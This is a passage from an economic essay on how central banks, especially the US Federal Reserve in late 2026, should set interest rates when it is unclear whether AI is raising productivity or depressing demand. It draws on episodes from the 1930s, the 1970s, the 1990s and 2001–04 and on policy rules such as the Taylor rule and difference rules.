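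Orphanides also calculated how much inflation a lasting error of this kind could cause. Suppose staff always see a gap of −6 percent when the true gap is zero. Taylor's formula then takes 3 points off the policy rate. The real rate returns to neutral only when inflation is 6 points above target, which adds the 3 points back. Inflation therefore settles at 8 percent instead of the 2 percent target. Musalem's history of the period also describes the harm done in bringing inflation back down, which included a severe recession and real interest rates that stayed high long after inflation had begun to fall.

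Taylor disputed that bad data misled the Fed. He argued that politics had influenced the official estimates and that serious economists, including Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair for most of the decade, ignored them. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, therefore looked for better estimates that were available at the time. By 1975, most published research put the natural rate of unemployment at about 5.5 percent. Economists then used a version of Okun's law in which each extra point of unemployment meant a 3 percent loss of output. Using a natural rate of 5.5 percent instead of 4 percent would therefore have reduced the estimated output shortfall by 4.5 points, about two-thirds of the correction implied by today's estimate of 6.2 percent.

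With this more realistic gap, the Taylor rule gives consistently higher rates than the Fed set. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell also found that the Fed reacted too strongly to the gap. Taylor's rule cuts the rate by half a point for each percent of slack, while they estimate that the Fed cut it by 0.7 to 1 point. With a gap of −10 percent, roughly what a well-informed economist would have estimated in 1975, the Fed's stronger reaction lowers the rate by an extra 2 to 5 points.

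The 1970 meeting suggests that at least some policymakers took the official gap seriously. By 1976 the Fed was setting its rate about 2 points above the rule, as if it already expected the 4-point correction that the government published the following January. Bad data therefore seem to explain the early mistakes better than the later ones.

Both sides agree that the Fed expected inflation to fall faster than it did. Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, found that the staff's inflation forecasts were about a percentage point too low on average. The Fed raised rates by more than one point for each one-point rise in forecast inflation, but the forecasts assumed that slack in the economy would bring inflation down.

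### The 1990s: a boom missing from the data

In 1996 the Fed had the opposite problem. Unemployment was falling below 5.5 percent, the bottom of the range that Fed staff considered safe, and productivity seemed to be slowing. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the first data showed that output per hour had grown only 0.4 percent over the year to the third quarter, a figure since revised to 2.5 percent.

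Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, didn't believe the early figures and reasoned from pay, prices and profits instead. In December 1995 he told his colleagues that "the data are lousy," according to the meeting transcripts cited in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010).

Suppose hourly pay rises by 4 percent and prices by 1 percent, while profit margins widen. Unless other costs are falling, unit labour costs must be growing by less than 1 percent, so output per hour must be growing by more than 3 percent. Greenspan also asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the official data. They found that the data implied two decades of falling productivity at unincorporated service businesses, which was hard to believe.

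Greenspan also attributed low inflation to workers asking for smaller raises because they feared losing their jobs to new technology. He dropped this explanation in 1999 because the fear had eased but pay growth still hadn't picked up. The distinction matters for AI because fear of being replaced can hold down pay and prices without any rise in productivity.

Fed staff raised their estimate of the productivity trend slowly at first and then very quickly.

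| Date of estimate | Trend productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| February 1997 | 0.9% |
| May 1998 | 1.5% |
| March 1999 | 1.9% |
| June 1999 | 2.25% |
| February 2000 | 3% |
| August 2000 | 3.5% |
| December 2001 | About 2% for 2001 and 1.5% for 2002 |

The estimate was highest seven months before the 2001 recession began. It was also much too low in 1997. If the true trend was 2.5 percent, assuming 1 percent for two years would have made the interest rate given by the Taylor rule 1.5 percentage points too high. Greenspan's inference helped the Fed avoid that mistake.

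But it didn't lead the Fed to cut rates. A substantial minority of the committee wanted to raise them in the second half of 1996, and Greenspan persuaded it to stay at 5.25 percent. The Fed raised the rate to 5.5 percent in March 1997 and left it there until the autumn of 1998 while inflation fell, so the real rate rose to about 3 percent. The Fed's cuts of 0.75 points in late 1998 were a response to Russia's debt default and the near collapse of a large hedge fund, not to productivity.

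Broaddus thought even this was too loose. In May 1998 he argued that in an investment boom, real rates should be higher now than later, because the best projects come first and returns fall as firms build more. Short-term real rates should therefore be above long-term ones, but bond yields showed they were about equal. He took this as a sign that the Fed was holding short-term rates too low. His record weakened his case, because he had voted for higher rates in late 1997 expecting inflation to rise, and it hadn't.

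Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor, made a similar argument in February 2000, when demand was clearly growing faster than supply. Firms were investing to use the new technology, and households were spending their stock-market gains. Meyer cited a staff forecast in which 0.2 points of extra productivity growth added half a point to demand growth. By then Greenspan agreed that share prices were driving too much spending, though he saw little sign of higher inflation. Wolman notes that the Fed raised its rate by 1.75 points between June 1999 and May 2000, to 6.5 percent.

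Later data confirmed that the productivity boom was real. Output per hour at nonfinancial companies grew by 3.1 percent a year from 1996 to 1999, up from 1.9 percent over the previous 25 years. Inflation stayed low while unemployment fell to about 4 percent. It is harder to say whether the Fed raised rates too late or too much, because the investment boom ended in 2000 and a recession began in March 2001. Greenspan was right about supply in 1996, but the boom did eventually raise demand too much, as Broaddus and Meyer had said it would.

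### 2001 to 2004: more output with fewer workers

Over the next few years, the United States came closer than at any other recent time to having a productivity boom and a demand shortfall at once. The recession ended in November 2001, but employers kept cutting jobs. In *The Jobless Recovery*, Bernanke (2003), then a Fed governor and later its chair, reported that they had cut 2.8 million jobs since March 2001, including 1.2 million after the recession ended. Output per hour had grown 4.5 percent a year since the end of 2001.

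At that pace, output has to grow by more than 4.5 percent a year before firms need any extra hours. Bernanke thought this was probably the main reason for the job losses. Managers were finally learning to use the computers their firms had bought in the 1990s, and demand wasn't growing fast enough to match what firms could now produce.

He also considered whether firms needed more staff but were nervous about hiring. If so, they would have asked existing workers to work longer hours or brought in temporary ones. But workweeks hadn't lengthened, and temporary agencies had regained only about 150,000 of the 500,000 jobs they had lost. The same evidence counted against the idea that expensive health insurance was the main obstacle to hiring.

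Mismatch was harder to rule out. Most layoffs were permanent, and 2.4 million of the lost jobs were in manufacturing, where imports may have caused around a third of the losses. Bernanke accepted that there might be less slack than the Fed thought. But most layoffs had also been permanent in the 1990–91 recession, and hiring had still recovered sooner. Core consumer price inflation had fallen by about 1.5 percentage points since the end of 2001, which would be surprising if employers were struggling to find workers.

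The job figures were uncertain. A survey of households, adjusted to count the same kinds of jobs as the employer survey, showed a loss of only about 600,000. Bernanke trusted the employer survey more, partly because statisticians might have overestimated immigration, and therefore the number of people in work, when producing the household figures.

The Fed's main worry was deflation. It had already cut its policy rate to 1.25 percent by November 2002, which left little room for further cuts if prices began to fall. According to Anderson and Kliesen, some staff simulations in June 2003 put the chance of deflation over the next two years as high as 40 percent. The Fed cut the rate to 1 percent that month. Productivity growth, which had helped the Fed in the 1990s, now added to the risk of deflation because it lowered costs when demand was already weak.

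Officials disagreed about how long the productivity gains would last. Fed staff thought firms were working their existing employees harder because they doubted that sales would hold up. Greenspan thought companies had become wasteful during the boom and were now finding cheap ways to save. He also noticed in September 2002 that margins were flat and executives were gloomy because they couldn't raise prices. Profits had been strong in the 1990s, and the change is consistent with weak demand.

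Princeton economist Alan Krueger challenged the productivity explanation a week after Bernanke's speech, according to Angry Bear's *Explanations for The Jobless Recovery*. An article in The Forward proposed using wages as a test. Lasting productivity gains should have brought raises like those of the late 1990s, but real wages were almost flat, which pointed to desperate cost-cutting. The test is weaker than it sounds, because workers have little bargaining power when unemployment is 6 percent, however good the technology is.

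Bernanke expected hiring to pick up within a quarter or two, and it did, but slowly. In a later speech reported by AJOT, he said that payrolls had grown by an average of only 60,700 a month since August, less than the roughly 150,000 a month needed to keep unemployment steady. According to an April 2004 speech from the Chicago Fed (2004), payrolls were still more than 700,000 below their level at the end of the recession.

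Productivity kept growing quickly until the middle of the decade, so Bernanke was right that much of the gain was real. The deflation never came, though nobody can know whether the rate cuts prevented it. Taylor later argued that keeping rates so low had fuelled the housing boom that ended in the 2008 crisis, but Bernanke disagreed.

The Fed didn't have to settle how much of the job loss came from productivity and how much from weak demand, because low rates were the right response to both while inflation was falling. It was harder to decide when to stop keeping rates low.

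### The 1930s: progress during a depression

The Great Depression shows how far demand can fall behind supply. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, estimated that TFP in the US private economy grew by 2.27 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, or about 31 percent in total, even though the period included the worst unemployment in the country's history. Progress was especially fast in chemicals, aircraft, electrical equipment and transport.

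The estimate depends heavily on the end year. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, compared 1929 with 1937 and found productivity growth of only 1.6 percent a year. But unemployment was 3.2 percent in 1929 and 14.3 percent in 1937, so idle capacity lowered measured productivity in 1937. Field preferred 1941, when unemployment was down to 9.9 percent and the United States had done only 2.5 percent of its military spending for 1941–45, so the war could hardly have taught firms much yet. A review published by the Hoover Institution gives a simple check on the result: the country used about as much labour and capital in 1941 as in 1929 but produced 33 to 40 percent more.

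In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) agree that technology advanced in the 1930s but dispute that it advanced faster than in any other decade of the century. They covered more industries and made a larger allowance for workers becoming better educated. They estimate that TFP grew 1.86 percent a year in the 1930s, compared with 1.98 percent from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 percent from 1960 to 1973. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), Field still calls the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century.

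The difference is small for a central bank, because better-educated workers add to capacity just as better machines do. An official in 1941 who assumed that the same labour and capital could produce no more than in 1929 would have missed almost a quarter of the country's capacity, by Field's estimate. By the lower estimate, and leaving out education, the official would still have missed a fifth.

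Policymakers in the 1930s worried about inflation too soon. In 1936 and 1937 the Fed doubled the reserves that banks had to hold, and a new recession followed, though economists disagree about how much the Fed contributed to it. Field argues that potential output by the time of the war was far higher than economists thought at the time.

In the 1930s, rapid technical progress continued for years without creating enough demand to employ everyone. A banking collapse and other shocks caused much of the Depression, so the decade isn't evidence that new technology causes depressions.

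### Which signs helped in time

Inflation was the most useful warning, though not always an early one. In 1973 it rose sharply while official figures still showed plenty of slack, which finally made economists question their estimates. In 1996 and 2003 low inflation suggested that the economy had room to grow. Official output gaps were much less useful, and early productivity data did not show the boom of the 1990s.

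Reports from businesses had misled some Fed officials before Greenspan used them successfully. In the 1980s several officials heard similar reports about computers and urged the staff to raise their estimate of the productivity trend. The staff kept their estimate between about 1 and 1.5 percent, and later data put average growth for the decade at 1.4 percent. The reports were more convincing in the 1990s because profits, pay and prices were also consistent with them.

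The table compares the same signs in two of these periods and now.

| Sign | 1996–99 | 2001–03 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core inflation | Falling | Falling | 3.3%, a three-year high |
| Unit labour costs | Almost flat by 1998 | Falling | Falling slightly |
| Profits | Strong | Margins flat in 2002 | Strong |
| Business investment | Booming | Weak | Booming |
| Employment | Growing fast | Falling | Growing slowly |
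| Output per hour | About 3% a year | About 4.5% a year | 2.1% over the latest year |

The present looks more like the late 1990s than the years after 2001, except for inflation. Greenspan was puzzled that inflation kept falling as unemployment fell. In 2026 unemployment is low but inflation is well above target, so there is less of a puzzle for hidden productivity gains to explain. Musalem says other forces also held inflation down in the 1990s, including growing world trade, shrinking budget deficits and a recession in Asia that made commodities cheaper. He thinks those forces are now absent or have reversed.

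Slow hiring is also less reliable evidence of weak demand than it was in 2003, because break-even job growth has since fallen from about 150,000 a month to roughly 30,000. Job growth of 60,000 a month was a sign of trouble in 2004, but today it could be enough to keep unemployment steady.

The job losses of 2001 to 2003 came after the computer boom had ended, when firms were getting more out of equipment they already had and no longer needed to buy as much. AI investment is still growing fast. If it follows the same pattern, rapid productivity growth, weak demand and falling employment would coincide only after the data centres are built.

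## Set interest rates while the diagnosis is uncertain

Central banks have to set interest rates before the data centres are built and AI's effect on the economy is clear. The Fed's next rate decision is on 9 December 2026. Officials need to know which explanation is most likely and how much harm they would do by acting on the wrong one.

The table compares four misreadings. The sizes come from the invented economy used earlier to explain the Taylor rule, with inflation at 3 percent.

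| Misreading | Mistake in the policy rate | Damage | First visible sign | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand shortfall read as a lasting boom | 2 points too high | Displaced workers stay unemployed and firms invest less | Hours and vacancies fall in many industries | Rates can fall quickly, but some careers may not recover |
| Lasting boom read as a demand shortfall | 2 points too low | Spending and share prices overheat, then inflation rises | Consumption and vacancies beat forecasts | Fairly easy before inflation rises |
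| Mismatch read as slack | 0.5 points too low | Prices rise but few displaced workers find jobs | Pay accelerates where workers are scarce, while unemployment stays high | Harder the longer inflation lasts |
| Expected gains read as realised ones | 1 point too low | Inflation now, and stagnation as well if the gains never come | Core inflation beats forecasts while TFP growth stays weak | Hard, because rates may have to stay high after the boom ends |

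The 2-point errors arise because staff who believe in a lasting boom raise their estimate of the neutral rate. If they mistook a shortfall in demand for a one-off productivity gain, they would still cut rates.

Three of these misreadings make the rate too low, but that doesn't justify always leaning towards higher rates, because staff can also mistake a real boom for overheating and raise rates when supply has grown. Money and Banking describes this as one of two serious risks for the Fed. The other is that AI disappoints after heavy investment has already raised measured productivity, so staff overestimate potential output and keep rates low for too long.

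### How far one piece of evidence should move opinion

Staff can update their view of the diagnosis with Bayes' rule, as in the example about fast and slow productivity growth. Suppose they think a boom and a demand shortfall are equally likely. They then learn that households outside the richest tenth have spent more for three months in a row. They judge that this would happen 70 percent of the time in a boom and 30 percent of the time in a shortfall:

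new odds of a boom = 1 × (0.7 / 0.3) = 7 to 3

The probability of a boom rises from 50 to 70 percent. If central bankers had learned instead that inflation had fallen, and thought this equally likely in a boom and in a fall in demand, the probability would have stayed at 50 percent.

Staff can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose card companies then report higher sales to the same households. This second figure should hardly change the staff's view, because it measures much the same spending as the first. If they treated it as separate news of equal strength, they would raise the probability of a boom to 84 percent.

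News about AI's abilities may help central banks with the diagnosis less than one would expect. Money and Banking describes a survey in which Karger and colleagues asked economists how slow, moderate and rapid AI progress would affect the economy by 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy explained about 16 percent of the differences between their forecasts of GDP growth, roughly 50 times as much as disagreement about how capable AI would become. The economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, which may look low after this year's advances. But even a central bank that knew exactly how capable AI would become would still have to do most of the diagnosis.

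### Turning the odds into an interest rate

Suppose the boom calls for a policy rate of 4.5 percent and the shortfall for 2 percent. With odds of 70 to 30, the average is:

0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.75 percent

This is the best choice if setting the rate too high is as harmful as setting it too low by the same amount, and if the harm grows with the square of the error, so that missing by 2 points is four times as bad as missing by 1. A rate of 3.75 percent is 0.75 points too low in a boom and 1.75 points too high in a shortfall. If harm grew only in proportion to the error, the central bank should choose 4.5 percent, because any cut below that would be more likely to do harm than good.

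The answer also changes if one kind of error is worse than the other:

best rate = (0.7 × harm from too low × 4.5 + 0.3 × harm from too high × 2) / (0.7 × harm from too low + 0.3 × harm from too high)

| Harm from errors of the same size | Possible reason | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Either mistake is easy to correct | 3.75% |
| Twice as bad if the rate is too high | The lower bound is near, or job losses last | 3.35% |
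| Twice as bad if the rate is too low | People are losing faith in the inflation target | 4.06% |

The *effective lower bound* is the level near zero below which a central bank can't usefully cut interest rates. A central bank near it should cut early, because it may be unable to make up for a late start. Money and Banking argues that this doesn't apply in the United States today, since rates are far above zero. That is true for ordinary mistakes, but in the two-sector model by Brault and colleagues, AI that takes over tasks calls for a cut of 3.34 points. From the current range of 3.75 to 4.00 percent, that would leave the Fed's rate at about half a percent.

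When inflation expectations rise, setting the rate too low does more harm, and the real rate falls unless the policy rate rises too. If people start to expect inflation of 3 percent instead of 2, the policy rate must be 1 point higher under either diagnosis to keep the real rate where it was. The average then becomes 4.75 percent, even with equal weights.

Lasting job loss is a reason to choose a lower rate. Barr cites research showing that people who start their careers in a weak labour market can earn less for years, and the evidence that AI is reducing hiring is strongest for new graduates.

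At the end of 2026, the US Federal Reserve seems to have more reason to guard against setting rates too low than too high, because inflation has been above target for almost six years and unemployment is 4 percent. If unemployment rose quickly while inflation fell, the case for putting more weight on jobs would be much stronger.

### When to move in small steps

The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it. Suppose spending is 2 percent above what the economy can produce. Staff think that each percentage-point rise in the policy rate lowers spending by 2 percent, but the true effect could easily be 1 percent stronger or weaker. The expected squared miss is then:

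(2 − 2 × rate rise)² + (1 × rate rise)²

Raising rates by 1 point should remove all the excess spending on average, but because the effect is uncertain, the expected squared miss is 1. Raising them by 0.8 points should leave a little excess spending on average, but it reduces the expected squared miss to 0.8, the lowest possible. The central bank should therefore raise rates by about four-fifths as much as it would if it were certain of the effect.

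AI could make the effect of interest rates harder to predict. A company racing to build data centres may ignore a quarter-point rise, while a smaller firm that borrows heavily may cancel a project.

Money and Banking applies similar reasoning to noisy estimates of the economy. If staff estimate an output gap of −2 percent but expect half of that to be error, the central bank should respond as if the gap were −1 percent.

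If the excess demand is real, however, small steps allow inflation to last longer, and people may come to expect it. Leaving the policy rate alone isn't necessarily cautious, because if expected inflation rises from 3 to 3.8 percent, the real rate falls by 0.8 percentage points. Money and Banking also argues that a central bank should move quickly once the evidence is clear, and should tell the public in advance that it might.

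### Rules that don't need the level of potential output

Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams proposed a different response to bad estimates. Instead of reacting to the level of the output gap, their rules react to how the economy is changing. A simple version of such a *difference rule*, applied once a year, is:

change in policy rate = 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × (output growth − trend growth)

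The formula starts from the current policy rate, so staff don't need to estimate the neutral rate or the level of potential output. Orphanides found in 1999 that real-time errors in the change in the output gap were about a tenth as large as errors in its level.

The benefit is clearest in the example from the 1970s, in which staff always estimated a gap of −6 percent when there was none. Under the Taylor rule, inflation settled at 8 percent. Under the difference rule, a gap that never changes has no effect, and the central bank keeps raising its rate until inflation is back at 2 percent.

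Staff still have to estimate trend growth, which AI may be changing. If the economy can grow by 3 percent a year but staff assume 2 percent, the growth term adds half a point to the policy rate every year that output grows by 3 percent. The rate stops rising only when inflation is 1 percent, a point below target, because the inflation term then subtracts half a point. This error is real but limited, whereas under the Taylor rule the error keeps growing until staff revise their estimate.

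The difference rule can also work badly after a slump. If output is 6 percent below potential but growing 4 percent a year, with trend growth of 2 percent and inflation on target, the rule raises the policy rate by one percentage point a year. Displaced workers might still be looking for jobs, and the Taylor rule would reflect this slack through the output gap if staff had measured the gap correctly.

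Orphanides and Williams found that underestimating the errors in the estimates does much more harm than overestimating them. This is a reason to give difference rules some weight when a central bank suspects that AI has changed the trend. Williams, who now runs the New York Fed, argued in May that policies designed to work reasonably well under many conditions are especially worthwhile when productivity growth may be shifting.

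### Where officials disagree

Kevin Warsh has made the best-known case that AI could lower inflation. He has argued that AI could make the economy much more efficient, allowing it to grow faster without pushing up prices, and that the Fed might then be able to cut rates. He bases this case partly on history. According to FedScoop, he told members of Congress that there would be more work and higher pay if AI followed the pattern of earlier technologies, though he thought this shock was probably bigger.

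Warsh has sounded more cautious since his nomination. At his confirmation hearing, he called AI potentially the "most productivity enhancing wave of our lifetimes" but said the Fed needed better data and shouldn't bet on gains that might not come, according to Asianet Newsable.

In a speech on 16 November, Kevin Warsh described three scenarios that Fed staff are studying. He called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

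- Workers and owners share the gains. Growth stays above its long-run average and the economy remains close to full employment.
- AI displaces some workers. Growth is still above average, but automation and frictions in the labour market push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment.
- AI disappoints investors. Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more.

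Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports a displacement scenario that leaves open how to set interest rates. The scenario includes labour-market frictions, which suggest a mismatch between workers and jobs, but also unemployment above its full-employment level, which normally means slack.

*Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) points out that the speech also left out inflation, although many of Warsh's colleagues blame data-centre construction for faster price rises. One of them, Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson, said three days after the speech that AI was raising demand and inflation now, and that productivity gains might ease prices only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He has also said that permanently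 faster productivity growth could raise interest rates.

Musalem's answer to the timing problem is to keep rates high enough to restrain demand now, and cut them if the productivity gains arrive and inflation eases. If the gains never come, the Fed will not have let inflation build up. This works well if the Fed can recognise the gains soon after they arrive. If recognition takes years, as it has in the past, waiting would do more harm than the strategy implies.

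Barr also thinks the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lower rates. He expects gradual adoption and painful but fairly short disruption in the labour market. Austan Goolsbee worries that people are spending gains they don't have yet, though he has accepted that uncertainty may be a reason to wait. Christopher Waller suspects that people spend less in advance than Goolsbee's argument implies, but he has asked for faster rate rises than most of his colleagues have because inflation is already too high. Their positions on rates therefore don't follow directly from their views on AI.

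Officials' views on unemployment may matter more later. According to investingLive (2026), Williams said in March that he didn't expect AI to cause structural unemployment, because new technologies create more jobs than they destroy. If he is right, a rise in unemployment would more often reflect slack, and the Fed should cut rates. Lisa Cook has argued that higher unemployment in an AI boom might not reflect slack, which would be a reason not to cut.

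The heads of the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada discussed the same problem with Warsh at Sintra, Portugal, in July. Most policymakers there agreed that it would be risky to cut rates in anticipation of a productivity leap, according to The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026). Warsh said that inflation was still too high.

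Christine Lagarde, the European Central Bank's president, acknowledged at Sintra that Europe was behind in AI investment. Less construction gives Europe a smaller early boost to demand. If European firms also replace staff with AI services from American companies, some of the lost wages become profits abroad. Europe could then face a demand shortfall while the United States is still overheating.

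Warsh has asked the Fed's task force on AI for recommendations by the end of the year, and these may change the debate. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helps lead the task force, expects both optimists and pessimists to be disappointed. He argued at a conference that regulation will keep AI from transforming health care, education and housing, which would limit both job losses and productivity gains (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). But the head of a large health system said at the same conference that AI was saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

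### The decision in December

The Fed cut rates three times in 2025. In September 2026 it raised its policy rate by a quarter point to between 3.75 and 4.00 percent, its first increase in three years, according to AFP's *Inflation bites*. It held the rate steady in October, though two policymakers voted for another rise. Free Press Journal's *US Fed Rate Hike* reports that minutes of that meeting show support for further increases and concern about how much of the AI buildout depends on debt.

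In November, Waller said the Fed might need to raise rates by half a point in December. A report then showed that employers had cut 6,000 jobs. Traders still expect a quarter-point rise on 9 December, to between 4.00 and 4.25 percent, but they have almost stopped betting on half a point, according to Saphir (2026). They now expect two more quarter-point rises in 2027 instead of three.

The Taylor rule gives a rough idea of the conditions that would justify the current interest rate. With core inflation at 3.3 percent, policymakers' neutral rate of 1.1 percent and output at potential, the rule prescribes about 5 percent, more than a point above the current range. The current rate would fit the rule if output were more than 2 percent below potential, which is hard to reconcile with unemployment of 4 percent. It would also fit if inflation were about to fall to roughly 2.5 percent. That could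 happen even without AI if the effects of tariffs and expensive energy fade, but most officials don't want to count on it.

The main argument against raising rates much further is that AI investment may be about to falter. Irwin (2026), in *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes*, describes a bad month for AI-related shares and for the debt that finances data centres. The bad month could be an ordinary correction or the start of the investment boom's decline. The Fed moved towards easier policy when financial markets were in trouble in 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019, but in 2016 and 2019 inflation was below target, so it had more freedom to ease.

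A quarter-point rise in December looks reasonable on this evidence. Spending and inflation have been too strong to justify waiting for a boom that might lower prices, and a rise that small is easy to reverse. Revisions could still show weak spending and job figures for November, and that possibility is a better reason to avoid a half-point rise than any forecast about AI.

### What interest rates can't do

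Central banks can use interest rates to influence total spending, but not to retrain a clerk as a nurse or give the clerk a share of the profits from the software that took over the job. Barr makes this point about *structural unemployment*, the kind that remains when the economy is healthy, and says that other policies would certainly be needed if AI raised it. He adds that past efforts to help workers through such changes have not been encouraging.

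Governments can also deal with a demand shortfall, and they can choose who gets the money. In the earlier worked example, workers spent 90 percent of their income and owners 40 percent. Displacement left demand 4.3 short of the economy's capacity of 103. The table compares ways to close that gap.

| Tool | Amount needed | Effect on displaced workers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower policy rate | 2.2 points | Helps those who can do the new jobs | Raises share prices and uses up room to cut |
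| Payments to workers, funded by borrowing | 4.8 | Replace lost income | Add to public debt |
| Payments to workers, funded by taxes on owners | 8.6 | Replace lost income | May discourage investment |
| Government purchases | 4.3 | Create jobs, if the work suits them | Slow to plan and start |
| Retraining | Little effect at first | Can reduce mismatch | Slow, with a mixed record |

Payments funded by taxes have to be almost twice as large as payments funded by borrowing, because owners cut their spending when they pay more tax. If workers spend only 20 cents more of each dollar than owners do, instead of 50 cents more, closing the gap takes payments of 21.5, a fifth of the economy's output. Taxing and redistributing income would therefore be an expensive way to manage demand, though it may still be a good way to share the gains from AI.

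Payments that support spending also raise the neutral rate, which reduces the risk that interest rates hit the lower bound. But if the problem is mismatch, payments funded by borrowing push up prices, and the central bank has to raise its rate to offset that effect. Displaced workers would still be better off with the payments, even though total output couldn't rise much.

Unemployment benefits are especially useful when the diagnosis is uncertain. Spending on them rises when people lose their jobs and stays low in a boom that keeps people employed, so the government doesn't have to know which is happening. But most US states pay regular benefits for at most 26 weeks, and 28 percent of unemployed Americans have been looking for work for longer. New graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits. Congress could make benefits extend automatically when long-term unemployment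 rises, which would help people displaced by AI without requiring anyone to prove that AI was the cause.

### What should change the diagnosis

Money and Banking recommends that the Fed say in advance what evidence would change its mind, and report on that evidence regularly. This makes it harder for officials to pick whichever figure supports the rate they already wanted. The thresholds below are rough judgements for the United States. They start from the view that people and firms are spending the gains from AI before most of those gains have arrived.

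| What to watch | Latest reading | Reading that should change the diagnosis | New diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core inflation | 3.3% over the year to October | Below a 2.5% annual rate for six months while consumption grows | Productivity gains are arriving |
| Adjusted TFP growth | 1.1% a year from late 2022 to late 2025 | Above 2% a year for two years | The gains are large and may last |
| Workweek and vacancies | 34.4 hours in October | Below 34.2 hours for three months, with fewer vacancies in most industries | Demand shortfall |
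| Unemployment and vacancies | 4.0% unemployment in November | Unemployment above 4.5% while vacancies hold steady | Mismatch |
| Employment among people aged 25 to 54 | 80.7% in November | Below 80% | Hidden slack |
| Investment in computers | Growing at a 37% annual rate in the third quarter | Two quarterly falls without faster consumption growth | The boom is ending and demand may fall short |

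Computer investment could change the outlook fastest, but a fall would be hard to interpret. Firms might stop buying because they have enough equipment and are using it well, or because they no longer expect it to be profitable. Either way, demand would fall and the Fed would probably have to cut rates. In the first case, TFP should keep rising, so the economy could grow quickly again once lower rates had revived other spending. In the second, capacity would have grown less than expected, which could limit a rapid recovery.
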